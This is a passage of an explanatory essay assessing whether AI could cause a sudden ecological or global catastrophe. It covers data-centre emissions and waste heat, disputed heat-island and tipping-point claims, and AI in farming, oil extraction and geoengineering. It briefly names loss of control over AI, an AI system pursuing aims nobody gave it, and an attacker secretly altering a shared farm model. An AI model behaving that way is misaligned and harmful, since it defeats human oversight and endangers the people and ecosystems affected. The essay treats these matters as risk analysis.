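# Could AI Cause a Sudden Ecological or Global Catastrophe? The Proposed Pathways and How They Have Been Assessed

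## What counts as a sudden catastrophe, and when has AI caused it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as reading, writing, planning, programming and recognising images. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the possible causes of human extinction and their likelihood, cites the letter but also notes that many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely. Other warnings concern disasters short of extinction, or damage to the climate and the living world.

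Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Two people who put the danger at one in fifty and one in a thousand may have different events in mind, and both may be counting disasters in which AI plays only a small part.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does very great harm across the world, though how much harm qualifies is a matter of convention. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), an essay collection that later writers still cite for its threshold, excludes an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. It includes an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if some region of the world is unaffected. These examples differ by a factor of a thousand, and the two editors saw no need for a more precise threshold. Many historical events qualify on death toll alone,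 including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars, and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

Forecasters cannot score a vague question, so they define catastrophe more precisely, and they also set a higher threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar and the institute describe, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. With over eight billion people now alive, 10% is more than 800 million deaths, about eighty times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure.

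The influenza pandemic of 1918 easily meets the 2008 threshold but not the forecasters' one. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts its toll at 1–5% of the world's population, with estimates from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths. The Black Death does not meet the forecasters' threshold either, because its deaths were spread over more than the five years allowed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on the forecasters' results, the plague and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

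*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI dangers, also sets its threshold for catastrophe near 10% of the global population, but it counts everyone a disaster affects, not only those it kills. Mass unemployment could therefore meet the threshold even if nobody died.

How common catastrophes look depends on the death toll used to define them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post, finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. If the threshold is 10% of humanity, the rate drops to 0.2% a year. Anyone who compares a forecast about AI with "the historical rate" has to say which rate they mean.

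An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second category includes outcomes that everyone might survive, such as Grey and Segerie's example of a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Extinction is not always an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, and a species that lasted as long as physics allowed would not have suffered a catastrophe of this kind. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Era of Global Risk* that extinction risk and existential risk be treated as separate categories, which is a good suggestion because different evidence bears on each.

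Nuclear war gives the clearest case of a global catastrophe that is probably not extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine, and he still judges that such a war would be unlikely to end the species directly. (Another modelling team expects less soot and milder effects.)

An ecological catastrophe is a large, lasting loss of the living systems or climate conditions on which people and other species depend, with no minimum human death toll. The most extreme case is a mass extinction, which in the geological sense means the loss of over 75% of species. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts five in the last 500 million years. Much smaller losses could also qualify, such as the death of most of the world's coral reefs, even if it caused far fewer than 10 million human deaths. A disease that infected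 only people could kill a tenth of humanity without being an ecological catastrophe. Ecological catastrophes also do not automatically threaten human survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a literature survey that found growing scepticism about the evidence linking ecological collapse to such a threat, though he also expects substantial global harm as ecosystems stop providing what societies draw from them.

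### Three clocks inside "sudden"

Beard and colleagues list several marks of a global catastrophe, including a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and companies together cannot control. "Sudden" can refer to how many years the conditions took to build up, how much warning people get, or how long the harm takes once something triggers it. These times can differ enormously for the same disaster. The entries below are rough orders of magnitude for typical cases.

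| Disaster | Build-up | Warning | Harm once triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange | Decades of building arsenals | Days or weeks of crisis, perhaps; about half an hour or less for a missile in flight | Blast and fire within hours, famine over the following years |
| Pandemic | Years in which a pathogen has chances to reach people | Days to weeks between the first known cluster and wide spread | Months to a few years |
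| Grid failure | Years of ageing equipment and growing dependence | Seconds to hours, sometimes none | Darkness within minutes, deaths over days and weeks if power stays off |
| Greenhouse warming | More than a century of emissions | Decades | Decades to centuries |

Harm is sudden when most of it arrives after the trigger faster than institutions can react. The last column is therefore the most useful for telling sudden disasters from slow ones, but only when compared with how fast people can respond. The build-up doesn't help, because it is long in every row. A pandemic that peaks in three months is sudden if a vaccine takes a year to make. If the same number of deaths were spread over twenty years, health services would have time to adapt. A blackout takes effect almost at once, but engineers who restore power by evening prevent most of the deaths that a long blackout would cause.

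Global warming, by contrast, is gradual. Bostrom and Ćirković judged in 2008 that greenhouse gases posed no significant globally catastrophic risk within several decades, and that the concern was what accumulating emissions would do over many decades or centuries. Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote the preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, compares climate change to COVID-19 in slow motion. The long warning makes a response possible, but he complains that it has not helped much because politicians have little reason to act on harm that will arrive after they leave office.

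Slow disasters can be as severe as sudden ones. Vast lava flows that lasted hundreds of thousands of years probably played a large part in three of the five major mass extinctions, while the leading explanation for the most recent is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across.

Tipping points complicate the definition of a sudden catastrophe. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes state through its own feedbacks, often irreversibly. A chair tilted back a little returns to its feet, but past a certain angle it falls over with no further push. In the climate, the push comes from greenhouse gases, and a feedback is an effect of warming that causes more warming. For instance, thawing permafrost may release methane, a greenhouse gas that warms the air and thaws more ground. Most such feedbacks only amplify the original change. A system tips when the feedback is strong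 enough to sustain the change by itself.

ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a more dramatic possibility from one climate model, in which the low stratocumulus clouds that reflect sunlight break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level. In the model, losing these clouds adds about 8°C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain this is.

Crossing a climate tipping point does not necessarily cause a sudden disaster. An ice sheet could pass the point of no return within a decade but take many centuries to melt. Even a complete halt to emissions after that point would not restore the ice sheet, but the flooding would come slowly. A claim that AI might push the climate past a threshold is therefore mainly a claim about irreversible change, and it needs separate evidence that the change would be sudden.

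### What it means for AI to be the cause

Today's AI agents are programs built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text. They work towards a goal over many steps instead of answering a single question. They can use software tools to run code, browse websites, send messages and operate other programs, so their errors can have effects well outside a chat window.

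AI could be called the sole agent of a disaster if a system pursued an aim that nobody gave it and caused large-scale harm. "Sole" here means that no human intended the harm, although people will have built the system, connected it and left it running. If an attacker uses an AI system to plan or carry out an attack, the system is a tool, and the attacker's motive and resources are part of the explanation. AI can also contribute to an accident, as when an automated warning system gives a faulty reading to a tired officer who has ten minutes to decide. Finally, AI can be a risk amplifier, which makes some other hazard, such as war or disease, more likely or more severe. For example, if AI sped up every branch of biology, it would increase the danger from dangerous biology too, even if no AI system misbehaved and no attacker used one.

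In his survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh takes three AI pathways to global catastrophe from the literature: warfare and military escalation, the faster development of other sciences, and a loss of control over the AI itself. The third is the most discussed and has the most direct link to extinction. In the first two, the destruction comes from things that people feared long before AI.

Grey and Segerie sort the risks by who or what is mainly responsible. Misuse is harm that people intend. Misalignment is harm from a system whose goals differ from what its makers wanted. Systemic risk, which they divide into decisive and accumulative forms, arises when AI becomes part of economies and institutions and no single actor intends the result. They warn that most real cases will mix these causes. They also apply the term "risk amplifier" to competitive races, accidents and corporate indifference, which make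 AI more dangerous. This reverses the meaning used above, and the two are easy to confuse.

### The counterfactual test

Labels such as "tool" and "amplifier" describe AI's role in a catastrophe but don't measure how large that role is. The useful measure is how much more likely or severe the outcome is than it would have been without AI.

Suppose a hypothetical hazard has a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe in any year, and widespread use of AI raises that chance to 0.7%. The increase is 0.2 percentage points a year, or 40% of the original risk. If the yearly chances stay constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe over thirty years is about 19% with the increase, compared with about 14% without it.

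AI adds 0.2 percentage points to an annual risk that was already 0.5%, bringing it to 0.7%. That increase matters even though the hazard is older than AI. If the catastrophe occurs, and AI only ever adds to the danger, the chance that it would not have happened without AI is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or about 29%. Most such disasters would have happened anyway, and investigators might not be able to tell whether a particular one would have.

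Risk depends on severity as well as probability. Baum (2009), in his review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, and Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, divides magnitude into how many people are exposed and how badly each would suffer. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and AI raises its annual probability from 0.5% to 0.7%. The expected toll, averaged over many possible years, rises from 500,000 deaths a year to 700,000. If AI also makes the catastrophe 20% more severe, so that it kills 120 million people, the expected toll becomes 840,000 a year. Together, the 40% rise in probability and the 20% rise in severity increase the risk by 68%.

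The main difficulty in practice is that nobody can observe the world without AI. An attacker who lacked an AI system might have used a search engine or hired an expert, so the fair comparison is with an attacker who has that help, not one who has none. AI may also reduce risk. Hadshar reports that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued it might improve security as well as degrade it. In the invented case, new dangers could add 0.3 points and better early warning could subtract 0.1, giving the net rise of 0.2, so an analyst who studied only the new dangers would overstate the effect by half.

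### From hazard to consequence

Every scenario of this kind starts with a hazard, a standing source of possible harm such as an arsenal or a fault in widely used software. An event such as a launch, an outbreak or a shutdown then turns the possible harm into actual harm. The consequences depend heavily on what people do next. Bostrom and Ćirković note that for many types of disaster, much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order. A long blackout kills mainly by stopping water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries.

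Because the harm requires every link in the chain, its probability is the product of the links' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have held. Suppose someone argues that AI-written control software could cause a global catastrophe through the power supply. The argument requires that the same hidden flaw exists in control rooms across many countries (say 90% likely), that the flaw shuts them all down on one day (90% likely, given the flaw), and that power then stays off so long and so widely that 10 million people die (2% likely, given the shutdown). The probability of all three is about 1.6%. Certainty about the first two links would raise it only to 2%, whereas doubling the probability of the third would double it.

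A pathway that requires several steps can be no more probable than its least probable step, and it is usually less probable. For example, Carlsmith's published pathway model, which Hadshar summarises, multiplies 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to reach about 14%. This limit applies to each pathway separately, and a disaster that could happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them.

The last step in a proposed pathway to catastrophe is often the least well supported, and the support weakens as the claimed harm grows. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Human efforts to learn of the threat and respond to it would also have to fail. Evidence that AI could help to cause 10 million deaths, even if it is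 good, is therefore only weak evidence that AI could cause eight billion.

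## Could the electricity and heat of data centres push the climate past a threshold?

A data centre houses computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, and the electricity they use affects the climate in two ways. Power stations that burn coal or gas release carbon dioxide, which traps heat for centuries, and the computers turn the electricity into heat. Some of the most alarming claims about AI and the planet concern this waste heat. They are also among the easiest to check, because the main quantities are known.

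### Electricity and carbon dioxide

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. The IEA puts this at 1.5% of world electricity, though dividing by the 28,600 TWh total in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives 1.7%. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by those that specialise in AI grew by 50%.

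In April 2026 the agency expected 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised this to about 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for some 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Much of the 2025 total was not used for AI, since data centres also handle email, video and banking. The calculations below attribute all 485 TWh to AI, so they overstate its effect.

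The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes emitted each year by the world's energy use. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the November outlook projects a faster rise, of 70% by 2030. From the same starting point, that would be about 300 million tonnes, or 0.8% of the world's current energy emissions.

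Data centres' emissions depend largely on the fuel used to generate their electricity. The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half in China, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. In the European Union, renewables would supply nearly 70% of data-centre electricity.

The Common Dreams article *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* quotes a climate researcher who calls the building boom the "nail in the coffin for the planet's life support systems". It reports that American developers plan about 180 gigawatts (GW) of new gas plants. If all of these plants were built and ran 60% of the time, they would emit nearly 400 million tonnes a year, about 1% of the world total. Many will probably never be built. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of gas generation at data-centre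 sites by 2030, and satellite images show that only about a fifth of such American projects have started clearing land or building.

Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Emissions of 350 million tonnes a year for thirty years would total 10.5 billion tonnes and add about 0.005°C. Global warming is the sum of many such small contributions, and it stops only when net emissions fall to around zero. A gas plant that opens in 2028 may still be running in 2060.

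### The planet's energy balance

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating infrared, an invisible form of light, into space. Sunlight reaches the Earth at an average of about 340 watts per square metre of its surface. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), a paper on physical limits to growth, states that clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30% of this sunlight. The planet absorbs the rest, about 240 watts per square metre. When the outgoing infrared matches the absorbed sunlight, the temperature holds steady.

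Radiative forcing is a change in this balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Carbon dioxide causes it by absorbing infrared on its way out. The usual approximation is:

ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing, C₀ the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C the new one, and ln the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the concentration adds the same forcing of 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7 W/m². Newer estimates are closer to 4 W/m². The rise from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 430 today gives 2.3 W/m².

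A warmer surface radiates more energy, so warming gradually cancels the forcing that caused it. The part not yet cancelled is the Earth's energy imbalance, currently a little over 1 W/m². Most of that surplus energy goes into the oceans.

Data centres also add waste heat to the Earth's energy balance. Their electricity use of 485 TWh a year, averaged over 8,760 hours, is 55 GW. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, this comes to about 0.0001 W/m².

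| Quantity | W/m², averaged over the Earth |
|---|---|
| Heat from data centres, 2025 | 0.0001 |
| Heat from data centres at 1,000 TWh a year | 0.0002 |
| Heat from all human energy use, about 20 terawatts | 0.04 |
| Carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times | 2.3 |
| A doubling of carbon dioxide | 3.7 |
| Sunlight absorbed | 240 |

Coal, gas and nuclear plants also discard heat on site, often one or two units for each unit of electricity. Including this heat could triple the first figure, to 0.0003 W/m². Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would still have more than ten thousand times the effect.

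Solar and wind power add very little new heat. A solar panel absorbs sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground beneath it, and the energy becomes heat in a data centre instead. The wind's energy would have turned into heat through friction anyway. A dark panel on pale desert does add some heat, because it absorbs light that the sand would have reflected. Fossil and nuclear fuels also add heat, because using them releases energy that would otherwise have stayed stored.

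For data centres on fossil power, carbon dioxide is a far larger concern than waste heat. Slightly under half of the 175 million tonnes emitted in one year of generating their electricity stays in the air for the time being, which raises the concentration by about 0.01 parts per million. The formula gives a forcing of about 0.0001 W/m² for this increase, the same as for the waste heat. But the heat escapes to space once the machines stop, while most of the extra gas remains, so after ten years at the same rate the forcing from the gas would be nearly ten times that of the heat.

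### The 6.5-year countdown

Two papers by William Zhu and Lei Zhu reach a much more alarming conclusion. The first, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), argues that the Earth can shed only a limited amount of heat, and that growth in computing could push heat past that limit and cause an "abrupt ecological phase shift". It draws on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes can make a system jump suddenly to a different state.

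Some ecosystems do behave this way, but Zhu and Zhu give no figure for their limit and do not identify a system that heat from computing would tip. A slightly warmer Earth also loses more heat, because infrared emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet has no fixed maximum rate of heat loss. If doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3°C of warming, as is commonly estimated, a permanent extra 0.0001 W/m² would warm the planet by about a ten-thousandth of a degree, and the warming would then stop.

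In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) assume that the world is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming, which they treat as a critical tipping point. They take the climate's effective heat capacity to be 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, so it could absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before reaching that point. Their starting value for Earth's energy imbalance is 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year over the whole planet. At that rate, warming would reach 1.5°C in 6.5 years.

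The 6.5 years is an estimate of how soon existing greenhouse warming will reach 1.5°C. The calculation holds the imbalance constant and includes no current or future heat from AI. Zhu and Zhu describe the result as the path without AI and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". AI enters only in a second scenario, in which runaway computing uses up the allowance in "4 to 5 years", and they give no calculation for that figure.

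Their own figures are enough to test it. Data centres released about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of heat in 2025, or 0.008% of the heat the planet gains in a year. Removing all of that heat would lengthen the countdown by about four and a half hours. AI would shorten the countdown to five years only if its heat averaged around 200 terawatts (TW) over that period, about ten times the power humanity now uses.

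Growth that fast is hard to imagine. An imbalance of 1 W/m² over the whole Earth is 510 TW, about 9,200 times the 55 GW that data centres use now. Reaching it within 6.5 years would take about 13 doublings, one every six months, and data centres would then use about 25 times the world's present energy supply. Thirteen doublings would take nearly sixty years at the 17% annual growth of 2025, and more than twenty at the 50% growth of AI-focused centres. The IEA expects roughly one doubling by 2030, and bottlenecks in chips and power equipment are holding growth back.

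Even if the six-month doublings happened, nearly all the heat would come in the last year or two, so the allowance would run out less than four months earlier. A vastly larger machine economy could create a serious heat problem if it were sustained for decades, but not this quickly.

The second paper also leaves greenhouse gases out of its equation for the planet's energy imbalance, although Zhu and Zhu acknowledge elsewhere that carbon emissions are the main driver. The equation adds human waste heat to AI's heat and subtracts any heat AI saves by making the economy more efficient. All human energy use comes to about 0.04 W/m², so waste heat cannot account for an imbalance of 1.36 W/m².

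Their threshold is also doubtful. The 1.5°C limit comes from the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and Common Dreams reports that UN agencies have warned that at least a temporary overshoot is now unavoidable. Passing the limit makes some tipping points more likely, including the loss of coral reefs, but it is not known to cause the global ecosystem collapse on which the countdown is based.

### The dispute over data heat islands

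Heating that is tiny as a global average could still be strong locally. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported preprint, claimed to have found such local heating. The study combined satellite records of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 with a database of more than 11,000 data centres. To limit interference from other human activity, it kept only the 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas. Removing unreliable records left 6,733 data points.

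For each site, Marinoni and colleagues compared the surface temperature around the start of operations with its average over the preceding years (five years in the main analysis). After they adjusted for the seasons, the surface was 2.07°C warmer on average, with increases ranging from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. Using comparison periods of one to ten years made little difference. An average rise of 1°C extended 4.5 km from the sites, and a smaller rise was detectable up to 10 km away. They estimate that up to 343 million people live within that distance.

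Press reports went further than the preprint's numbers support. TechRadar, for example, claimed in the headline of *'Like many small fires'* that the heat islands "may dramatically alter global climate". Even if all 8,472 sites had the full effect and none of their circles overlapped, the Earth's average surface temperature would rise by a few thousandths of a degree.

Andy Masley, a blogger, argues that computing does not cause the local warming either. Satellites measure the temperature of surfaces such as roofs, car parks and fields, not of the air. On a sunny day, roofs and paving can be 20°C or more hotter than grass. The satellite data come in squares 500 metres across. If new buildings and paving cover a tenth of a square and are 20°C hotter than the grass they replaced, the average for the square rises by 2°C, even if the computers are off. Nearby roads, warehouses and power equipment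 could produce the fainter warming further out.

Masley also checks whether waste heat could explain the warming. A large data centre drawing 100 megawatts would supply about 12.5 W/m² if all its heat were spread over a circle 1.6 km in radius. Keeping the ground there 1.5°C warmer, roughly the rise the preprint finds at that distance, would take at least 15 W/m². Most of the heat rises or blows away. He guesses that 2–5% reaches the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02–0.05°C, or 1–3% of the observed rise. The guess is rough, but the heat would be insufficient even if all of it reached the ground, which is impossible, and most data centres are much smaller.

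He admits that his explanation doesn't fully account for the timing. Construction takes many months, so new roofs and paving should warm the surface gradually, yet the preprint's graph shows a sudden rise when operations start. He first suggested that builders add the hottest surfaces last, but withdrew the idea after people who knew more about architecture objected. The opening dates in the database may be imprecise. Waste heat doesn't explain the sudden rise well either, because operators usually fill a data centre with servers over months or years, and the graph levels off almost at once.

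The preprint has no comparison group. Measuring the same change around new warehouses of similar size would show how much of it comes from construction, and measuring air temperature upwind and downwind of data centres would isolate the effect of their exhaust heat. Masley points to a later study that took such air readings and found slight warming very close to data centres, which fell to almost nothing a little further away. For now, buildings and paving are the better explanation for most of the 2°C, but the sudden step remains unexplained.

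### Small pushes and local strain

A small push can be enough to tip a system that is already on the edge of a tipping point, but that push could come from any source of emissions as large as data centres. AI mainly changes when the threshold is crossed. If data centres produce 1% of the emissions that are carrying the climate towards a threshold ten years away, they bring the crossing forward by about five weeks.

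AI's indirect effects on energy use could be larger than its direct ones. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI might raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save energy equal to 3% of present final consumption. Total emissions depend far more on overall energy policy. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that the agency expected emissions to stay fairly flat to 2030, even as electricity demand grew by 3.6% a year, because renewable power was growing too.

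Data centres already cause serious strain in some places. They accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025 (Razzouk 2026, *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*). Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can now supply at their peak, though Asianet Newsable notes the IEA's caution that companies will not build them all. Neighbours may also face constant noise and, in dry regions, heavy demand for cooling water (Rogelberg 2026, *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*).

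Data centres can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Where supply is tight, a new data centre may force a utility to build power lines and generators, and other customers may share the cost. The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can lower the price for everyone if the grid has spare capacity, because the fixed costs are spread over more sales.

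## Could AI used in farming, extraction or climate engineering break ecosystems?

AI can affect the environment indirectly, through what people use it to do. If it helps a company find oil, for example, somebody will probably burn that oil, and the emissions may be far larger than those from running the computers. Indirect effects could also reach farms, forests, fisheries and the upper atmosphere, and they are much harder to measure than a data centre's electricity use.

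### How an AI product could damage an ecosystem

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, trace these indirect effects through three levels. Germany's research ministry funded the assessment, which they wrote for the German Informatics Society, a professional body for computer scientists.

The first level is structural conditions: a few large firms dominate AI, regulation is weak, investors want quick returns, and outsiders can't inspect the systems. These conditions enable amplification mechanisms, which turn ordinary commercial use of AI into pressure on the environment. The last level is the impacts, such as polluted water, lost local knowledge, or a food system that recovers less easily from drought. Impacts can also feed back into the conditions. For example, if AI-targeted advertising raises sales, the profits can pay for better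 targeting.

One of the two mechanisms that matter most here is the rebound effect, a rise in consumption that follows a gain in efficiency and cancels some of the saving. Suppose AI route planning cuts the fuel needed for each delivery by 20%. If cheaper and faster delivery leads customers to order 10% more, total fuel use falls by only 12%. Fuel use would grow only if orders rose by more than 25%.

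In 1865 the economist William Jevons described the extreme case, in which more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. Schön and colleagues use "rebound effect" and "Jevons' paradox" as synonyms, but economists usually keep "Jevons' paradox" for cases where consumption ends up higher than before. Partial rebounds are common, but it is harder to show that efficiency gains raised consumption overall. The assessment gives the example of Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains. Meta attributes this to new uses that the gains encouraged, though a fast-growing company would probably have used more electricity anyway.

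Path dependence means that past choices make some later choices more expensive. In the extreme case, called lock-in, the alternatives are no longer available. A recycling plant that has bought sorting robots, dismissed its human sorters and signed up for yearly software updates will find it costly to return to human sorting, even if the robots work poorly.

The evidence for the framework is thin. It comes from a narrative review, in which researchers choose and interpret studies without a fixed protocol, and one of the three authors selected them. Schön and colleagues added six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, two each on farming and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste. They acknowledge that such interviews can show how a mechanism might work but not how often it does. They also describe AI's large-scale disruption of ecosystems as unquantified.

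### Many farms, one adviser

AI products already advise farmers on when to plant, water, spray and fertilise. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) found 1,114 companies that sold AI analysis, sensors or robotics for farming, forestry and fish farming, although the count includes firms whose products contain little AI. Farming was the most prominent sector, and investment was heaviest in China and the United States.

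It is less certain that the advice will be the same everywhere. A food-security expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues fears that developers will train their models on data from large, wealthy farms. Such models might not account for the local crops that small farmers in poorer countries grow. Galaz and colleagues use the term "transfer context bias" for the error that results when a model that works in the setting it was built for is used in another where it fails.

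The German assessment's most direct evidence of this failure comes from waste sorting. A robotics researcher trained a sorting model at one American recycling plant and found that it didn't work at another plant nearby. But a waste-robotics company that had the same problem gave up on a universal model and now builds one for each site, which sometimes takes one person only a week. Poor transfer can therefore lead companies to build local models, which would make the advice less uniform.

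If farms follow similar advice, they may grow fewer kinds of crops in larger fields. Automation pays best on big farms, which can spread its cost over more land, so Galaz and colleagues expect it to encourage larger and simpler landscapes. This is the most speculative step in the argument about farming. Farms were becoming larger and more uniform long before AI, and Galaz and colleagues concede that it will be hard to separate AI's effect on land use from other causes.

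The danger of uniformity itself is well established. Fields and forests with fewer species cope less well with drought or a new pest. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop, because most of the country's hybrid maize shared an inherited trait that made it vulnerable to it. Seed companies switched to other varieties, and the harvest recovered the following year.

Shared software could create a similar weakness among farms that grow different things. If 1,000 farms each have a 2% chance of receiving ruinous advice in any year, and their advisers make independent mistakes, about 20 farms will suffer each year, and almost never more than 40. If they all rely on one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, no farm suffers in 98% of years, but every farm suffers in the other 2%. The average loss is the same, but neighbours, insurers and grain stores can absorb 20 failures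 and perhaps not 1,000. An attacker could also make every farm fail at once by secretly altering the model.

People can also harm ecosystems by misusing good tools. Galaz and colleagues report that many farmers use precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser rather than less, hoping for higher yields. Surplus nitrogen pollutes rivers and coastal waters, so this is an observed harm.

The potential benefits are large too. AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022) reports that two billion people lack secure access to food, and better advice could raise their harvests or reduce the water they need. The research it describes, by Tzachor and colleagues, recommends precautions that would preserve most of this benefit. According to a summary by TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, these include involving ecologists in the design process and testing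 farm AI in simulated settings before wide release.

### Forests, fisheries and the price of efficiency

Galaz and colleagues argue more broadly that managing living things for efficiency can harm ecosystems. Greater efficiency may be harmless in a traffic system, but a forest or fishery depends on species and processes that look redundant in a normal year. For instance, several kinds of insect may pollinate the same crop, and the spare ones matter only when disease kills the others. Maximising one product tends to remove these spares, and the ecosystem may then cross a tipping point into a different state, a change ecologists call a regime shift.

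AI systems that manage fisheries or forests would be trained on historical catches or tree growth, so they would become less reliable as a changing climate alters those ecosystems. A regime shift may also come without warning.

People have made this kind of error without AI. Canadian government scientists overestimated the northern cod stock off Newfoundland for much of the 1980s, partly because fishing fleets kept finding the remaining fish. Their estimates covered the whole fishery and helped to destroy it within about a decade. The government closed it in 1992, and the stock has still not fully recovered. The mistake could spread to more places if many agencies adopted the same AI model.

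AI could also help prevent an ecosystem collapse. Researchers already use it to analyse environmental measurements, survey marine life and track the illegal wildlife trade, and a better count might have revealed the decline of the cod sooner. Much depends on whether managers check the model's results against independent surveys and the knowledge of people familiar with the local waters.

### Cheaper oil and gas

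The oil and gas pathway has fewer steps than the farming one. Companies use AI to find and manage deposits, which lowers the cost of extraction. They then produce more fuel and prices fall, so customers burn more of it and the planet warms.

AI is in use, but its effect on output is uncertain. A petroleum engineer told Schön and colleagues that India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites, and that all three wells were productive. This doesn't show how much AI helped, because ordinary surveys also find oil and there was no comparison with them. A climate-policy expert complained that most of what outsiders can learn comes from promotional videos and occasional interviews.

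Both experts thought AI more likely to increase extraction than to bring the industry into line with climate goals. The policy expert compared AI to fracking, a drilling technique that opened up huge reserves that companies couldn't reach before. The same expert also worried about path dependence, because cheaper production would keep oil companies competitive for longer and delay the switch to other energy sources. These are informed opinions, and neither expert measured the effect.

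Oil and gas account for just over half of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use, so even a small increase in the amount burned would matter. If AI raised it by 1%, emissions would grow by about 200 million tonnes a year, slightly more than the emissions from powering all data centres today. This applies only if total consumption rises, but oil from a new field may replace oil from a more expensive one, in which case total emissions would hardly change.

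AI can also help cut the industry's emissions by detecting methane leaks, though someone still has to pay to repair them. Energy production releases around 120 million tonnes of methane a year, and each tonne warms the planet about as much as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Preventing a tenth of these emissions would be equivalent to avoiding about 360 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than the 1% rise in fuel use would add.

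### Sunshades and termination shock

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most widely discussed version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another substance into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it would form a haze of reflective particles. The haze would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for decades.

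If a large programme stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock. The size of the shock depends mainly on how much warming was masked. At the current rate of roughly 0.25°C a decade, ending a programme that masked 0.25°C would add about a decade's worth of warming, while ending one that masked 2°C would add about eighty years' worth, much of it within the first decade or two.

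Trisos, Amatulli and colleagues, in *Potentially dangerous consequences for biodiversity of solar geoengineering implementation and termination*, modelled how this would affect wildlife. They calculated climate velocity, the speed at which a species would have to move to stay in the same climate. It is the climate's rate of change over time divided by its rate of change across space. If a plain warms by 0.02°C a year, and the temperature drops by 0.01°C with each kilometre towards the pole, its plants and animals would have to move 2 km a year.

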